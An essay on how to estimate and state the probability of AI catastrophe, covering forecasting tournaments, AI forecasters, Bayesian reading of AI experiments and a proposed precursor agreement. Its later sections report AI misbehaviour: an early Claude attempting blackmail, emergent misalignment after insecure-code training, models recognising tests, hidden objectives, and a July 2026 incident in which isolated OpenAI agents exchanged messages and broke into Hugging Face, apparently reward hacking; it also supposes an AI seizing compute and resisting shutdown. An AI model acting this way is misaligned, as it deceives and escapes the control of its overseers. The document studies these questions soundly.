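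Averaging over all true probabilities between 0 and 1%, F's advantage is ε/4, or 0.0025 per question. The standard deviation, which measures how much luck typically moves the result on one question, is about √ε/2, or 0.05. Over *N* questions, the standard deviation of the average is 0.05/√*N*. A result that follows a bell curve has a 95% chance of being above zero when its expected value is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so F needs

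√*N* = 1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025 ≈ 33

which makes *N* about 1,100. If only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, as in the original thought experiment, F and G need a hundred times as many, or about 110,000. The same method gives slightly lower numbers for the Brier score.

| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% |
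|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 80,000 | about 800 |

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens. Seeing none happen would therefore suggest exaggeration, even without a second forecaster for comparison.

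We can detect inflated small probabilities in principle, but someone would have to write a thousand questions about rare events that don't share a cause, then wait for the outcomes. The persuasion tournament had only 172 questions, on all subjects. Even if a forecaster passed a thousand-question test on coups, earthquakes and bank failures, we still wouldn't know whether that skill extends to extinction.

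### How far ahead a record reaches

Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic forecasts in the 1980s. As Harford recounts in another column, Tetlock's 2005 book reported that the experts were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Tetlock and Gardner knew of no evidence that anyone could predict more than the obvious about politics or the economy ten years ahead.

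Superforecasters can predict events further ahead than other people, but only by months. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecast of extinction by 2100 covers a period about ninety times as long as 300 days.

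Astral Codex Ten calls research on twenty-five-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in the evidence on long-range accuracy. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which countries' borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes than for nuclear weapons.

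These results suggest that some knowledge stays useful for decades, and that specialists may be more likely to have it than good general forecasters. That is mildly encouraging for AI experts. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and several countries had already built nuclear weapons before 1988. AI changes quickly, and nobody has yet seen a superhuman AI system being built.

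### What the tournament's first results show

The persuasion tournament offered a more direct test, because participants forecast both near-term AI progress and extinction by 2100. If the people who forecast near-term progress most accurately had agreed about extinction, that would have been a reason to trust their estimate.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the tournament's organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the first 38 outcomes with the forecasts. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. On three other AI tests, covering mathematics,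 general knowledge and reading long texts, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 7% to 20% chance and the experts 21% to 44%.

The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, but they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so the true ratio is much smaller. These results are also evidence about who understood AI progress, not about what a powerful system would do.

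Better forecasts of progress might still have raised the superforecasters' estimates of extinction somewhat. But their median was only 1% even when they assumed human-level AI by 2070, so expecting faster progress wouldn't have raised it to the experts' 3%.

Both groups overestimated progress on green hydrogen, so their errors about technology were not all on the side of caution. The superforecasters predicted a price of $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Individual participants did much better than members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Neither formula could produce a useful p(doom), because the first would always predict survival and there is no trend in extinctions for the second to extend.

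The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter, so the record so far supports neither worried people nor skeptics. The missing correlation is only weak evidence that no connection exists, because 38 questions are too few to measure an individual's skill well, and many of them concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

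The results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 recommendation that anyone who insisted on using these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. They based it on earlier research that had found experts to be less accurate forecasters. In this tournament, the experts did as well as the superforecasters overall and better on AI.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 on how quickly AI develops, but their estimates of extinction will still be untested.

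### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The tournament's reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, can work even though it seems circular. Suppose several people estimate the number of beans in a jar, and each earns more the closer she comes to the others' median. If they can't talk to each other, each does best by counting carefully, because careful counting would lead the others to a similar answer.

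Researchers have tested the method on questions such as how much various Covid-19 policies would help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring, but point out that it assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that people have no easier way of predicting each other.

Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction. If there is little evidence to find, more effort may not help. And since the tournament published its results, forecasters can easily predict each other by looking up the last median. A superforecaster in a new tournament might study AI for a month and come to believe that the risk is 4%. If she expects the others to do the same work and reach the same conclusion, she should report 4%. If she expects them to start from the published 0.38% and adjust it slightly, she'll earn more by reporting something near 0.4%,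 and the organizers won't learn what she found.

Keynes described a similar problem in 1936. He compared investors to newspaper readers who compete for a prize by picking the most popular faces from a hundred photographs. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will choose, while they guess what she and everyone else will choose.

Estimates from later tournaments could therefore converge because the forecasters had all seen the same number, without anyone learning more about AI. To an outsider, this would look like agreement based on data.

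### AI forecasters

People can now also ask AI systems for forecasts. In February, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a public comparison of AI and human forecasters. Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead, but Metaculus projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, found that the professionals had won each of four quarterly contests by a large margin and were still beating individual AI systems in May.

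Other contests have been closer, including the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. Forecasters at Metaculus then gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. An AI won it on September 5, and others came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times article reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

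Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9 on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the best specialized AI scores 68.8. Ordinary people score 62.8, and language models without special preparation score just over 61. The institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, explains that "parity" here means statistically indistinguishable, and compares the recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

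Luck matters a lot in a cup with about fifty questions. Preseen's system was in fortieth place partway through the summer, a few months after coming third, and only two of the ten best humans from the spring were still in the top ten. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. But the overall trend is clear, and AI systems can do in minutes research that would take a skilled person days.

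What these systems have shown is that they can forecast ordinary events a few months ahead. Astral Codex Ten asked people at the Forecasting Research Institute what remains untested, and most of the answers affect p(doom):

- AI systems may be worse at *conditional* forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. The institute found about a year earlier that they were.
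- Nobody knows how well they can predict what a policy would cause. Researchers are testing this with Freeciv, a strategy game that they can replay after changing a single decision.
- Human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.
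- No AI forecaster has existed for long enough to have a record over decades.

The experts also said that when an AI forecaster is told to assume powerful AI will arrive soon, it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies. This flaw is worrying here because a p(doom) depends on those implications.

Astral Codex Ten suggests testing long-range skill by removing an AI's knowledge of modern events and asking it to forecast them. An AI that knew nothing after 1990 could build up a thirty-year record in an afternoon. That would be far better than waiting until 2056, if researchers could be sure the AI had no later knowledge. But the record would still cover a period without superhuman AI or human extinction.

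### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began using AI forecasters to estimate the risk from AI, in a project called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Harford reports that AIRO puts the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which launched the project, gives a slightly higher figure for 2050. AIRO updates its forecasts weekly, so the number may have changed in the two weeks before Harford's column appeared. The event is a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares AIRO's estimates with those of the institute's expert panel, which answered a similar question in May and June.

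| AI kills at least 10% of people | AIRO, September 10, 2026 | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four models that score highest on an index of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short justification and its main sources. AIRO reports the median of the four answers.

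At launch, two of the models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Both have access to the same published estimates on the web, so we couldn't treat their answers as independent even if they agreed. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.5, the average of all four would be only as accurate as the average of 1.6 independent forecasters.

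The timing of the risk is a bigger problem. In AIRO's estimate, less than a thousandth of the risk before 2100 falls in the first twelve months, a period already three times as long as the Metaculus Cup. Nearly all of the estimated risk therefore falls in a period for which nobody has tested AI forecasters.

The project also uses the models to estimate how the risk depends on AI progress. Conditional on faster progress over the next six months than each model had forecast, AIRO's estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This estimate could help governments, but it is both conditional and about AI, two of the weaknesses that Astral Codex Ten describes.

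AIRO's most useful forecasts may be of smaller disasters, because people will be able to check them. It estimates the chances of various levels of harm from AI, such as 100,000 deaths or an equivalent $220 billion in damage. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from these smaller losses. If AIRO predicts them well for several years, people will have good reason to use it when planning for cyberattacks and epidemics. Its record would be relevant to extinction only if the smaller disasters and extinction had the same causes.

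## What experiments and incidents with AI systems can show

Researchers can learn about AI without waiting for a disaster by testing today's systems, studying accidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and trying to fix the faults they find. This work constantly produces data. Whether the data should change a person's p(doom) depends on the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an observation multiplies that person's odds of catastrophe.

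### Two theories that predict the same present

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues mathematically that data from AI experiments and incidents mostly can't ground the probability of a catastrophe. Its author accepts Bayes' theorem and generally approves of putting numbers on uncertainty, but claims that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would end up with roughly the probability of catastrophe it started with.

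The essay contrasts two pictures of superhuman AI. Bostrom compared building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which AI is an approaching asteroid and the people who hope it will make them immortal resemble a cult. Suppose a theory based on the asteroid picture predicts catastrophe and one based on the surgery picture predicts safety. Both can predict that this year AI will improve quickly, some accidents will happen, and humanity will survive. Such a year is about equally probable under either theory, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither side has much reason to change its estimate.

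Lowering a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 90% to 10% changes the odds from 9:1 to 1:9, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of 81 against catastrophe. Four independent observations with a ratio of 3 each would be enough (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). At a ratio of 1.05 each, it would take about 90 observations, and at 1.01, about 440. If the ratio is exactly 1, no number of observations would change the estimate.

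At best, the data then give partial identification, which means they narrow the answer only to a range, as in a survey that most people don't answer. The economist Charles Manski, who developed the theory, recommends reporting the whole range first and then showing how much each extra assumption narrows it, so that readers can see which part of an answer comes from the data. Suppose that two groups of theories fit everything we know about AI equally well, and that the first gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and the second 5%. The data then allow any figure from 5% to 90%. Someone who gives the first group 90% of the weight has a p(doom) of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 5%, or 81.5%, while someone who gives it 10% of the weight has a p(doom) of 13.5%. New data that fit both groups equally well don't change the weights, so the 68-point gap remains.

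People often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. But according to the essay, a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. In the mathematics the essay uses, a theory's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves the theory's prior probability. The same theory can take a short program in one programming language and a long one in another. Similarly, someone who thinks in terms of alignment research may need few words to describe a deceptive machine, while someone who thinks in terms of institutions may need many. A difference of just over six bits, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter, changes the odds between two theories by a factor of 81, which alone could separate a person at 90% from a person at 10%.

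### One observation read in opposite directions

The same observation can also move people's estimates further apart. In the essay's example, a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. A pessimist concludes that AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control it, while an optimist concludes that the scare will lead governments to regulate before anything worse happens. Suppose the pessimist starts with a 90% probability of catastrophe and applies a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while the optimist starts with 10% and applies a ratio of 1/1.5. The pessimist moves to 93% and the optimist to 7%, which widens the gap from 80 points to 86.

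*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an optimistic article, discusses an experiment on whether a language model would carry out an insider trade. The model almost never did when its instructions strongly discouraged this, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. The article presents this as reassuring, because the model seemed to be guessing what people wanted and obeyed once they told it. A more worried reader could answer that a model is dangerous if it breaks the law whenever nobody remembers to forbid it.

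If many observations divide people like this, agreement takes much longer. The pessimist's odds, at 90%, are 81 times the optimist's, at 10%. Suppose that each observation changes this ratio by 5%, and that 60 out of every 100 observations bring the two closer while 40 move them further apart. The net progress is then only 20 steps per 100 observations, so agreement takes about 450 observations on average, instead of the 90 needed if every observation brought them closer. If half of the observations move them further apart, they don't tend towards agreement.

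But opposite readings often depend on a further claim that people can check. The optimist who lowered their estimate after the security scare expected governments to respond. If no government has done anything after a year, the optimist should raise the estimate back to where it was.

### Whether ordinary knowledge is enough

A reader of the essay objected that people already know enough to tell the theories apart. The reader imagined a planet that has never been struck by a meteor, where the inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They understand physics, so it would be strange to call their chance of extinction unknowable. The reader thinks AI is similar, because people who argue about doom make claims about algorithms, economics and politics that all connect with things we can observe. On this view, an ideal reasoner who traced every connection could settle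 the question with today's evidence.

The author agreed that evidence can ground the probability of a meteor strike in the example, because the inhabitants all accept the same account of what meteors do and their telescopes can measure this one's path. With AI, people disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and more facts can't settle that disagreement if a theory that predicts catastrophe and a theory that predicts safety both explain them perfectly.

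That is true of theories that make identical predictions, but the essay doesn't show that the real ones do. Its main theorem assumes likelihood ratios close to 1. Theories are also easy to adjust after the event, but a theory gains support only from outcomes it gave a high probability beforehand. Suppose four independent events happen, and one theory had given each an 80% chance while the other had given each 50%. Together, the events favor the first theory by 1.6⁴, or about 6.6 to 1, even if supporters of the second can now explain all four.

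The essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave everyone's priors intact. This can't be right for a theory about when the danger will come. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would bring a 5% chance of catastrophe every year should expect only a 0.6% chance of living with it safely for a century. We don't have this kind of evidence, because nobody has lived with such an AI for even one year.

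### A theory that fits every observation

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse two leading pessimists, Yudkowsky and Soares, of holding a theory that no present evidence could contradict. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book to which the paper responds, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will develop preferences alien to ours and, once they are powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

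Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker AI systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever find it plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why this doesn't reassure them in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website. They argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about what drives it, because developers train it until it acts friendly, and a model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. They think strange or stressful situations are more revealing, and they list six worrying cases, including an early version of Claude that tried blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that fed users' delusions. In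 *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* they discuss Claude models that resist attempts to make them harmful. They call this weak evidence because a model that cared only about some crude substitute for harmlessness would resist too.

Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away any behavior in this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people have enough experience with coworkers' cookies to know that poisoners are extremely rare, and nobody has similar experience with machines more capable than humans. Still, it is fair to ask why bad behavior should count for more than good behavior.

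A failed test can consistently count for more than a passed one. Suppose that a model with good motives passes a certain test 98% of the time, while a model that has only learned to look good passes it 90% of the time. A failure is five times as likely from the second model as from the first, and a pass is 0.92 times as likely, so one failure is much stronger evidence than one pass. Still, 19 independent passes would cancel a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares can discount a long record of good behavior only if the passes are not independent, perhaps because a deceptive model can recognize a test and pass every time.

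In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. thinks that the best current models probably know when someone is testing them, and that a model has little reason to rebel until it could succeed. If so, the absence of plots today is about equally likely whether or not later models will be dangerous.

The six cases don't decide the matter either. Barnett and colleagues say that every behavior on the list is human rather than alien, noting for example that Hitler was a real person. S.K. answers that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals was not human. S.K. adds that human motives would be little comfort anyway, because aligning AI might then be as hard as keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism. Nobody had written down beforehand which behaviors would count as alien, so both sides could interpret the list to support their view.

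They disagree more usefully about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could adjust only the genes, which hold far less information than a brain, while *gradient descent*, the standard method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network. They therefore expect developers to get roughly what they train for. One reader replied that developers have less control than this suggests, because they make all those adjustments using a simple overall measure of success. If Barnett and colleagues are right, training a model to do one narrow thing should have fairly narrow effects.

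### Flawed code

Jan Betley and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions were badly misaligned, for example praising Nazis or saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

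Neither side seems to have predicted this. Researchers the team surveyed before publication found the results very surprising, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted them. The results count against the idea that developers get roughly what they train for. But Barnett and colleagues could argue that they support their other claim, because a model that goes from sabotaging code to admiring Hitler is acting like a human villain rather than an alien.

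Yudkowsky and Soares took the experiment as slightly good news. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* they reason that if bad behaviors are correlated, good ones may be too, so training a model to behave well in one respect could improve its behavior in many others. They don't expect this to help much with a superintelligence. Its idea of goodness might only resemble actual goodness, as when the model Llama 2 refused to explain how to gut a fish, calling this unethical. A model can also have an accurate idea of goodness without being motivated by it.

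Two leading pessimists became a little more hopeful after an experiment in which an AI model praised Nazis. The same result gave optimists who trusted training to be predictable reason to worry a little more. This would bring the two sides only slightly closer because, as the Cosmos Institute points out, nobody has modelled how such results relate to extinction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

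In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. A week after the attack, OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

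Both sides can claim to have expected something like this. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the measure of success without doing the task properly. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that training gives AI systems drives that nobody intended.

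How much the incident should change the odds depends on which theories we compare. Suppose a pessimist had given an incident this serious a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2026, an optimist who expected accidents had given it 20%, and an optimist who thought safety training already worked had given it 2%. The break-in would then favor the pessimist over the first optimist by only 1.5 to 1, but over the second by 15 to 1. It is strong evidence that today's safety training is inadequate, but many people who expect humanity to survive already believed that.

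The incident is also evidence about whether developers will get more than one chance to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI can kill everyone, when engineers can still correct mistakes, from the time after, when one mistake is fatal. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. The July agents fit that description fairly well, since they could break into a company but couldn't stop OpenAI from containing them.

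S.K. doubts that such a period would be enough, and cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company improves its AI one generation at a time and still fails to notice when a model becomes misaligned, because the researchers can't read the model's reasoning. METR was at least able to study how the July agents had reasoned and worked together. If investigators can't do this after a future incident, that would be evidence for S.K.'s view.

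### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers (AI systems that do research themselves) had mitigated all ten alignment failures it tested. Barnett and colleagues would predict this result. They say language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them.

Yudkowsky had also allowed for successes of this kind. S.K. quotes him as seeing a "decent chance" that companies will eventually stop chatbots from inducing psychosis, by using patches that push the strangeness further out of view. He fears that patches that work on weak systems will fail on a superintelligence. A pessimist can therefore accept Anthropic's result and hardly change their estimate.

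Ten successes out of ten are also consistent with a fairly high failure rate. If the automated researchers succeeded only 74% of the time, they would still have about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. The test could also include only failures that somebody had already identified, because nobody could have checked whether the researchers had reduced unknown ones.

Suppose Anthropic's result has an 80% chance of occurring in a world heading for safety and a 60% chance in a world heading for catastrophe. The ratio is then 4 to 3 in favor of safety, and about 15 independent results like it would lower someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 90% to 10%.

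A test in which the failures are hidden would distinguish the theories better. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams of human researchers to identify it, and three succeeded. Many pessimists expect this to get harder as models become better at concealment, while optimists expect detection methods to keep up. Repeating the test on each new generation of models could therefore produce likelihood ratios far from 1.

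### From a failure rate to extinction

Suppose a company reduces the share of tasks on which its agents misbehave from 1% to 0.1%. Anyone with access to the agents could check this improvement, but it doesn't mean that the chance of extinction has also fallen tenfold. If a million agents each do one task and fail independently, there will be about 1,000 separate failures, and people can use the other agents to help contain them. If the million agents instead share a fault that appears only in one rare situation, they could all fail together when it arises. The failure rate in a test on randomly chosen tasks could be 0.1% in both cases.

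Counting losses instead of failures raises a different problem, which is how to extrapolate from small losses to very large ones. This is possible for asteroids because the same physics applies to all sizes. It is harder for wars. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a *power law* to past wars, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by the same factor. According to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, his formula gives any new war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people.

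But Braumoeller's figures count only combatant deaths, and no war could kill 8 billion combatants. The formula would even give some probability to a war that killed 80 billion people, about ten times as many as are alive. According to the article, the largest events are usually rarer than a power law implies, so extending the line tends to exaggerate the danger.

Extrapolating from small AI accidents to large ones could just as easily hide the danger. In a hypothetical year, 1,000 AI accidents cost more than $1 million each, 100 cost more than $10 million, and 10 cost more than $100 million. If the pattern held for larger accidents, one costing more than $1 trillion, the amount in the fourth step of Carlsmith's model, would happen about once in a thousand years. This would be a good estimate if large accidents had the same causes as small ones, for example if the same software errors did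 more damage in a larger company, but a poor one if small accidents came from errors and the largest came from systems that resisted correction. titotal expects that the same exercise with deaths caused by AI would give a very low probability of extinction, but thinks this would describe today's technology and not the future systems people fear.

Researchers can partly test whether the same mechanism produces small and large accidents. They could fit the line to accidents that cost less than $10 million and see whether it predicts the number that cost more than $100 million. They could also check whether the causes of the larger accidents appear among the smaller ones. Even a good match would support extending the line only slightly beyond the largest accident so far.

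### Precursors agreed in advance

Waiting for the catastrophe is no use as a test, partly because it might kill everyone. Any survivors could never confirm that humanity had lost its prospects permanently, because recovery might always come later. *Unprecedented Catastrophes* makes this its second main argument. Any rule that decides after a limited time whether a loss is permanent will be wrong about some futures. People could agree to count a loss as permanent if it lasted 1,000 years, but they would then be estimating the probability of a different event.

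The essay's author proposes looking for *precursors*, events that rival theories agree would come before a catastrophe. One suggestion is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on whether seeing the precursor should raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. Otherwise one side could call it the start of the disaster and the other could call it a useful warning. It would be easy to write down such an agreement, and it might look like this:

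- **Event:** An AI system obtains at least $1 million worth of computing power without permission, and keeps running on it for 30 days after its developer tries to shut it down.
- **Exclusions:** The event doesn't count if a person directed the system to do this, or if it happened in a test that gave the system the opportunity on purpose.
- **Deadline:** December 31, 2028.
- **Judges:** Each side chooses one judge, and those two choose a third. The developer lets them see its records.
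- **Meaning:** Both sides give the event a 40% chance if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 10% chance if it is not.

The threshold is $1 million rather than $100 million so that people would see the event in time to respond. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. If it doesn't, the ratio is 60% divided by 90%, or two-thirds.

| | p(doom) now | If the event happens | If it doesn't happen |
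|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 97% | 86% |
| Optimist | 10% | 31% | 7% |

Both people now revise their estimates in the same direction, but a single precursor still leaves those estimates far apart. Four independent precursors with the same ratios would raise the optimist's estimate to 97% if all of them happened, and eleven would lower the pessimist's to 9% if none did.

An agreement like this can lead both sides to converge on the wrong number, because they choose the 40% and the 10% themselves and may choose badly. The event might also lead governments to impose strict controls, so the two sides have to allow for the likely response when they choose the percentages.

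Evidence could eventually replace some of this judgment. If the two sides also specified thefts of $10,000 and $100 million, they could count how often a small theft led to a larger one and how often developers stopped it first. But they would have no record of how often a $100 million theft led to the end of humanity, so they would still have to judge that probability.

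## How to state and use an estimate that lacks an objective basis

A government that has to decide this year whether to restrict AI can't wait until someone has measured the danger. Its advisers can only give it their judgment, but they can state that judgment so that others can examine it, and they can work out whether the decision depends on the probability they estimate.

### Words and numbers

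In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but when they wrote to President Kennedy, they said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". General David Gray, who wrote the phrase, expected readers to take it as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable and approved the invasion, which failed.

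*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this kind of vagueness discards real knowledge. It used 888,328 forecasts from tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, on questions such as who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Forecasters answered in percentages, and the researchers replaced these with coarser categories like those intelligence analysts use. One official American scale has seven equal categories. The lowest runs from 0% to about 14%, so forecasts of 1% and 13% both fall into it.

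Rounding the forecasts into coarser categories consistently made them less accurate. Friedman and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, since experts tend to be overconfident and rounding might have corrected their most extreme claims. Barbara Mellers, a member of the team, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the lost information came from the most accurate forecasters.

This is a good reason to put a number on p(doom), but it doesn't show that the precision of anyone's estimate is justified. Friedman and colleagues could show that the difference between 1% and 13% mattered because they knew which events had happened. Nobody can do the same for extinction, so someone who says 12% may know no more than someone who says 10%.

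### One number or a range

A forecaster who thinks 10% sounds too exact might say "between 1% and 20%". This could mean that the forecaster puts the probability at 10% but expects other sensible people to differ, or that the forecaster has no single degree of belief. Philosophers call the second kind of belief an *imprecise credence* and represent it with a set or range of probabilities.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise credences but gives an example in their favor. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics about such bags, and 54% seems no better than 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object is toothpaste.

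Elga quotes the statistician Peter Walley, who held that when people have little evidence, their beliefs should be indeterminate "to reflect the lack of information". The philosopher James Joyce agreed, and argued that a person with ambiguous evidence should keep every set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude, rather than spread probability evenly over the possibilities. Joyce could therefore distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin whose bias is unknown, whereas Alexander gives a 50% chance of heads for both.

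Imprecise credences can make it hard to learn from evidence, though. A person who holds a range of probabilities updates both ends by Bayes' theorem. If the range is 1% to 20% and an observation has a likelihood ratio of 3, the new range is about 3% to 43%, which is wider. Someone who starts with every probability strictly between 0% and 100% will still have all of them after any such observation. A range therefore has to exclude some probabilities to be useful, and choosing where it ends can be as arbitrary as choosing a single number.

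Elga has a different objection, which is that people with imprecise credences have no good way to make decisions. He imagines someone offering you two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. You know in advance that you will be offered both, one right after the other:

- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

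If you accept both, you are certain to gain $5. The table shows the average gain from each bet at different credences in H.

| Credence in H | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 50% | +$2.50 | +$2.50 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

Bet A is worth taking if your credence is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single credence will take at least one. But if your credence is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, so it seems reasonable to turn down either. Turning down both means giving up a guaranteed $5, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do.

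A government could make the same mistake. It might reject a plan to prepare for dangerous AI because the risk could be low, and then reject a plan to profit from safe AI because the risk could be high, even if doing both would leave it better off whether the risk is high or low.

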